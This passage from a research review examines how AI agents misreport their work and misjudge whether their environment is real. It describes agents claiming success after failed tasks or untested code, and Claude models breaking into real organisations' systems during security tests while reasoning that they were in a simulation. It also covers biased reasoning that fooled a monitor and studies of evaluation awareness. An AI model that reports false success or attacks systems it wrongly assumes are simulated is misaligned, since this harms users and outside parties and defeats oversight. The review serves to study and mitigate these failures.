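*Repair* measures whether the report resembles the plan more than the log:

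repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / number of claims = (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5

The result is positive because the agent claims a test run it planned but never carried out. If it had reported only the two edits, repair would be (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5.

In the 2,646 sessions with a plan to compare, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This wasn't necessarily a fault, since developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code after a session with high divergence. Across the sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. The Spearman correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the sessions identically.

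Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains everything that the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be positive when divergence is zero. Repair can be no higher than divergence × planned steps / claims, and the example reaches that limit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the limit. When divergence was highest, the typical report was closer to the plan than to the log. This result is more informative because the definitions don't require it.

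The six types also group together actions that differ in important ways. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Searching and testing both count as *execute*, so the repair measure can't detect that the agent never ran the tests.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to check the claims directly, using a language model to judge those that simple rules couldn't match to the log, but the model's judgments were unreliable. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model found support for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support is therefore probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it.

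They also caution that none of this shows that the agent intended to mislead. The agent may have believed that the tests passed, or it may have based its summary on the plan because the plan makes a coherent story. An unsupported claim that the code passes its tests can also be true, since the code may be able to pass them even if nobody has run them.

Reports also leave out most of the work, mentioning about one command in eleven. That is unavoidable when a typical session has 59 commands and a typical report has four claims, but a developer who reads only the report has little to check it against.

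Agents also depart from a plan when researchers ask them to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time, with the plan in their input. The agents carried out all the checkable steps in the planned order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They did so less often when the plan was longer. On Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, the share of such runs fell from 25–39% for plans of four or five steps to 4–11% for plans of more than ten.

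When software enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a set of programming problems. So some departures from a plan seem to cause failures, even though they made no difference to how often developers corrected the code. The ALFWorld gain may also be partly because the method that worked best there tried several plans and kept the most promising result.

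### Reporting success after a failure

The most harmful self-report is one that describes a failed task as finished, because the user has no reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*. For example, an airline's agent might confirm a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

Advani compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 36% of those failures, or about 6% of all conversations. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, two Claude 4.5 models in about 30–35% and Qwen3 Max Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model wrote long chains of reasoning about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

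False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. An independent check may discourage false claims or expose them early. But telecom was the only domain with such a check, so something else about it could explain the difference.

In a second collection, where agents used personal apps such as calendars and payment services, the agents gave an explicit status of "success" in 76% of the failures. This figure is less relevant today because the models, which included GPT-4o, are old. It also excludes agents that gave no status and types of agent that always record a success when they finish.

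A company might ask another language model to read each conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, and they were poor at separating false successes from true ones. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Advani attributes the low scores to the judges taking confident closing language as evidence of success. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge still scored only 0.64 with the closing message removed.

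A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the conversations they reviewed would be false alarms. The classifier also needs separate training for each domain, because its score dropped to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

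Language models that control simulated robots make similar errors. According to *From Language to Action* (2026), every model tested except Claude sometimes mistook failure for success. Claude never failed, so it could not have made this error.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agents saw only what the robot's camera would show, got no message about whether an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The researchers separately scored how often an agent completed the task and how often it both completed the task and reported this correctly.

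| Model | Completed | Completed and correctly reported | Frequent reporting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 56% | False report in 25% of tasks |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 40% | 37% | False report in 37% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 40% | 17% | No report in 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 25% | False report in 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 21% | False report in 70% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same number of tasks, but InternVL often kept moving around the house after reaching its goal until it ran out of steps. A model with a small gap between the two scores can still give unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is small because it completed few tasks, and most of its reports were false.

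In each of the ten models studied most closely, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. The agents may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have reported success to end the task. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was too far away or something blocked their path. This raised both scores by 13 or 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4, it cut false reports by 23 points but raised correct ones by less than one point, partly because the model more often gave no report. Better information about individual actions therefore helps an agent only if it already bases its report on what it has achieved.

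A false report may also be predictable from a model's activations before the model writes it. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B some tasks that they could complete as instructed and others that they couldn't, for instance because a file was unavailable. A report counted as accurate if the agent said it had used a substitute, and as overstated if it implied the task was complete when the log showed otherwise, regardless of intent.

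A linear probe combined activations from the first step, the last few steps and the point just before the final report. It separated overstated reports from accurate ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. Language models that read the log and the report reached at most 0.84.

The probe could do well partly by detecting that a task was going wrong, so its success doesn't mean that the models knew their reports were false. All the overstated reports came from the impossible tasks, while many accurate ones came from tasks that worked normally. In Qwen3 8B, the predicted risk was already high early in the run, and in all three models the probe did worse without the first step, which contains little besides the task itself.

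### Beliefs that lag behind the environment

Some false reports may begin with a false belief about the environment. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees a knife on a countertop, writes that it still needs to find one, and searches elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of this kind on ALFWorld from agents they had trained. They measured the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and comparing the model's scores for the two answers:

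belief = [score for "yes" − score for "no"] with the history − the same difference without it

Subtracting the second difference removes any general preference for "yes" or "no". The researchers reversed the sign when the correct answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

They took this measurement three times. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief. After acting but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result moved them slightly towards the right one, but their belief stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. The agents seem to assume an action's outcome, much as models reading a single sentence assume that a carpenter finished the gazebo, and then fail to correct the assumption.

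When the researchers added an accurate description of the environment, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The agents could evidently do the tasks when they had the right information, although the description may also have helped by repeating it just before the decision. All 100 cases involved an agent that had ignored what it saw, so they show how the error develops but not how common it is.

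Agents can make a similar error after trying to undo a mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The researchers put each agent into a faulty state and checked whether it could return to an earlier one. A settings file can change without any difference in the screenshots, so they also repeated the remaining actions from a successful run and counted the recovery only if those actions still completed the task.

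The agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state unless instructed to. Instructions raised the success rate by an average of 18 points, but even the strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often failed.

After an incomplete recovery, some agents continued as if it had worked. In one case, the agent needed a font menu that had been open in the original state. In the restored state, the menu was gone and a terminal window covered the document, but the agent still scrolled down to look for Times New Roman. Bang and colleagues give examples of this kind of error but don't report how often it happens. Such errors may help explain why recovery attempts did little to improve overall success. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate went from 70.3% to 71.8%, while that of EvoCUA 32B, an open model specialised in computer use, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs,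 so neither change is firm evidence of an effect.

### When the history hides the error

Long tasks produce more text than a model can use well, so many systems shorten an agent's history, repair it or pass it on to another agent. They could also remove the agent's mistakes in the process. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a mistake is removed from the history but its effects remain.

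One experiment used 319 saved states in which an agent filling in a grid had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same state, including the wrong value, but with different versions of the history.

| History given to the new agent | Next entries filled in correctly |
|---|---|
| Original, including the error | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
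| Original, plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Error replaced, so the first agent appears to have stored the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but one helped and the other did harm, which suggests that the new agents weren't simply copying any value they saw. The researchers suggest that an agent assumes it needn't revisit an entry marked as done. That would explain mistakes on that entry, but most of the loss came from other entries, which they can't explain.

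The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling the truth, because the helpful note came from the user while the false correction appeared as the first agent's own action, and models may give more weight to a user's message. Writing the note also requires the right value, which a system that shortens histories usually won't have. But the six-point loss from the cleaned history doesn't depend on the note, because it was measured against the original history.

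A second experiment varied both the environment and the history. After an agent using personal apps changed a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change and gave the next agent a receipt reporting either success or failure. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
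| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

The agents did better with the accurate receipt in both situations. They could skip a necessary step after a false report of success, or repeat a completed one after a false report of failure. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Checking the database before continuing would have prevented both errors.

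Six more models received the same histories. At the researchers' stricter statistical threshold, the benefit of a success receipt depended on the real state of the database in six of the eight models. GPT-5 showed this dependence only at the usual threshold, and GPT-4o mini showed no clear effect.

The researchers created these disagreements deliberately, but agents can also cause them. In the runs that supplied the saved states for the first experiment, agents declared the grid finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. Such a receipt accurately records what the agent stored, but doesn't show that the value was right.

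### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is to ask the agent for honest reports. The table shows the share of overstated reports in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. One prompt told the agent not to give up easily, and the other told it to report anything it couldn't do. The last two columns show the results with audits added. When the probe detected a high risk, the agent had to review its evidence before continuing or correct its final report.

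| Model | "Don't give up" | "Report limitations" | "Don't give up", with audits | "Report limitations", with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 38% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 33% | 20% | 10% |

The honesty prompt alone prevented more than half of Qwen's overstated reports and about a third of Gemma's. Audits helped more, and combining the two worked best. The main experiments didn't include an audit before every report, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the probe. A developer without access to a model's activations could still require an audit each time, though this would make runs longer.

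Another remedy is to have the agent state its beliefs before it acts. Wang and colleagues asked agents to write down what they expected from their last action, compare this with the actual result, and update a short description of the environment. This raised success over standard methods in every comparison they reported. DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, gained only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points when it already reasoned before each action. Two Qwen models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, trained to use the method, gained 10 points on average.

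The extra writing alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded in 49.8% of tasks with this method and in 46.3% when it only reflected on its work several times, which took slightly more text. The method can also save computation, because the agent's short description replaces most of the history. But the model writes down what it expected when the result is already in its input, so the expectation isn't a true prediction. The method would be stricter if the model recorded its expectation before running the command.

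A short description of the environment can also be wrong, and once it replaces the history, the agent may have no earlier text to correct it from. It is therefore important to keep what the agent believes separate from what is true. *Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulated kitchens, where the simulation holds the real state of every object while the agent keeps its own record of where it last saw things and which containers are open.

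They tested whether that record helped Qwen-Plus on 51 cooking and cleaning tasks. One version of the agent kept its record throughout a series of tasks, and the other lost it after each small group of actions.

| | Record kept | Record repeatedly erased |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the simulation accepted | 45.9% | 41.8% |
| Requests to look at the kitchen | 95 | 976 |
| Text processed (tokens) | 27.1 million | 23.6 million |
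| Tasks completed | 6 of 51 | 6 of 51 |

The record let the agent look around much less and made its actions slightly more reliable, but it didn't help the agent finish more tasks. There were so few successes that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The study also shows why counting the actions the simulation accepts is a poor way to measure success. In one task, the agent had to pour squash, a drink concentrate, into a glass. Without its record, it picked up the glass, which the simulation accepted, but never poured anything.

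The remaining remedy is to link each claim in a report to the action that verified it. "I edited the settings" needs only a link to the edit, but "All tests pass" needs a link to a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that software should mark claims like the second when the log contains no action that could have verified them. In their examples, this would have caught the session where the agent only searched through the test files.

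They didn't test whether these links make reports more accurate or help developers detect errors. Their failed check also shows that a language model may match claims to actions too readily. Fixed rules could handle common claims more reliably. For "All tests pass", a program could look for a test command that ran after the agent's last edit and returned no failures. An earlier test run wouldn't count, because the edit could have broken something.

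Even a correct link to the log may not show that an agent's claim is true. Pakhomov and colleagues found hundreds of runs in which a receipt confirmed a wrong value, and a link to that receipt would have made the agent's report look verified. The action behind a claim therefore has to test the result the user asked for. In the example of the new database server, the agent would need to start the application and check that it can connect.

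## Whether a situation is real or simulated

An agent can record each of its actions accurately and still be wrong about where they take effect. Developers often test agents on simulated computers, where breaking into a server harms nobody, but the same commands would be an attack on a real server. The agent therefore has to judge whether its whole situation is real, as well as the status of the events in it.

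A language model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one may harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The opposite mistake may lead it to abandon a harmless exercise, and its developers may underestimate what it can do. Gemini 3 made the first mistake when it classed real news as fiction, but this did little harm because the model was only answering questions.

### Security tests that reached the internet

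In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. It announced three on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it added the fourth and examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

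| Model | What it did | How its reasoning classed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated outside system, and later stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
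| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Real, but included in the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system after trying to give up on the task | Part of the exercise |

Only the first two models misidentified the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized.

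### How the models discounted the evidence

Early on, Mythos 5 came close to concluding, correctly, that the internet it was using was real. It wrote that one website's defences looked like those of the real internet, and that if it was real, publishing its package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. But in the same passage, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When outside companies' scanners later installed the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

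To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real, had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. The research model showed a smaller gap, of 66% against 31%, in the period when it was investigating the question.

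Some of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't read that there was no internet access, and reading that is a good reason to expect a simulation. But the model's behavior in other experiments is harder to excuse. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of the runs with that statement it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

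A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its input, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Models that handle retractions poorly also seem to rely heavily on the most recent text.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

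It is less clear whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences, and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called its environment simulated. Such tools can produce false statements, so Anthropic considers this weak evidence. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the transcripts, so its comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is carrying out its own investigation.

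The biased reasoning also misled a second model, an automatic monitor. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When it saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

### What a small chance of harm implies

An agent doesn't need to be sure that a system is real before it should stop. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10, that acting on a real system does 1,000 worth of harm, and that stopping is worth 0. If p is the chance that the system is real, then

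expected value of acting = 10 − 1,000p

This is negative when p is above 1%, so an agent that is 98% sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because acting has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10.

Anthropic's researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 run to ask how likely it was that the target was a real outside system. The model answered 5%, which makes acting worth −40 on these invented values. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and, without new evidence, lowered it to 1–2% or less, which is close to the break-even point. It also argued that the next step was harmless in itself and that it would stop if it met what looked like a genuine identity check. Across all cases where the model admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when challenged, and stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time.

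For Opus 4.7, p must be the probability that the target was both real and outside the exercise. When prompted, the model gave an average estimate of 25%, which makes acting worth −240. Making the company look more real had no effect on the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the system from 69% to 23%.

Checking can be better than either acting or stopping. If a reliable check subtracts 1 from the payoff and p is 5%, an agent that checks first and acts only on a simulated system can expect 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. The research model ran checks but misread the results.

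### Why "this is a simulation" doesn't settle the matter

Someone who writes in a prompt that there is no internet access is committed to that claim, but it can still be false. The claim is usually strong evidence, because the people who set up a test normally know how it works. If only one such prompt in 1,000 is wrong, the odds that the internet is real are 1 to 999, which is low enough for the agent to act.

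Suppose the agent sees something that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet become 100 to 999, or about 9%. The agent is still probably in a simulation, but the chance of harm is now nine times the limit. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to about 91%.

A perfect simulation would produce the same evidence, so a model can always offer that explanation. But a replica of the whole internet would be extremely hard to build, while a wrong setting is an ordinary mistake. Training may make a simulation seem more likely than it is. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

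One objection is that an agent can't be tested or given hypotheticals if it doubts every stated premise. When asked what a hospital should do if its power failed, such an agent would reply that the power is on. Security researchers also need agents that will attack a simulated company when told to.

This is a good argument against doubting everything, which the calculation doesn't require. An answer about a hypothetical power cut normally does no harm if the power is on, so the agent doesn't need to check. If the possible harm is 20 instead of 1,000, the agent can go ahead as long as the chance that the system is real is below 50%. It can therefore accept the premise for most of its work and check it before the few actions that could seriously harm outsiders.

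An answer to a hypothetical request can still be harmful, however, since instructions for a real attack work just as well if someone requests them for a story. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that presenting harmful requests as hypothetical made Qwen 2 7B comply 30 percentage points more often.

Test designers can also make stopping easier. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic reran the research model with a working way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its original target gone.

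### Better behaviour or better recognition

Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents to test other models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their results therefore don't show what they would do on a real system they mistook for a simulation.

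The same problem came up after a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

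Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The usual way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts. The best of their models had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

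*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and newer commercial models did better than older ones from the same company. These scores aren't directly comparable with the human figure because the transcripts were different. Open models were weaker in the study by Nayan and colleagues. The best of 37, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714 on chat transcripts, compared with the human score of 0.819 they cite.

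Asking a model whether a situation is a test may make it suspect one. AUROC corrects for this only if the question raises suspicion equally for all transcripts. A model could also answer dishonestly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

### Tests or the style of tests

Probes read a model's internal activations, so researchers can use them without asking the model whether it thinks a situation is real. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. When they applied the probe to four collections of prompts for testing deception, it classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the collection.

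But test prompts often look different from ordinary requests. For example, they may offer four lettered answers. Devbunova separated the prompts' format from their purpose in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on the first and third kinds of prompt in the table, and the retrained probe on all four.

| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe says "test" | Retrained probe says "test" |
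|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in their usual format | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | Use | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions | Use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the exam format. The retrained probe did much better, but it may have learned to detect where the prompts came from rather than their purpose. All the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and one language model had rewritten all the ordinary requests.

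Models asked directly also rely on format. On the same kind of data, the best open model that Nayan and colleagues tested scored only 0.622. But they found that probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when test questions were reworded, even though the rewording made some models' answers much less accurate. This suggests that the probes detect more than the exact wording, but they could have relied on the questions' content, which stayed the same.

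Even a perfect test detector would not detect whether a situation is real, because a test need not simulate anything. An arithmetic exam question simulates nothing, and AISI's test ran on the actual internet. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were right that they were taking part in a test but wrong about which systems belonged to it. None of these probing studies compared tests on simulated systems with tests on real ones, so they did not separate whether a situation is a test from whether it is simulated.

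### Changing what the model represents

Interventions show whether such a signal affects behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their probes could separate tests from ordinary use in every model, but a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such mention. Steering the activations towards "test" made three of the four steered models clearly more likely to mention being tested.

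A model's behaviour in tests matters more than what it says about them. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to undo the effect. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so the gain may have little to do with recognising tests. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

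Nayan and colleagues found a clearer effect on behaviour when they steered three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once. Steering towards "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering towards "ordinary use" made them succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

Telling models in the prompt that the situation was real reduced their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 12.2% across 35 models, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced it to 13.2%. Mentioning a test therefore made the models more cautious, whereas steering Llama towards "test" made it less cautious. This may be because the steering direction partly represents "nothing real is at stake" rather than "someone is checking". Researchers could investigate this by steering a model along that direction while it works on a system that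 the prompt describes as both real and part of a test.
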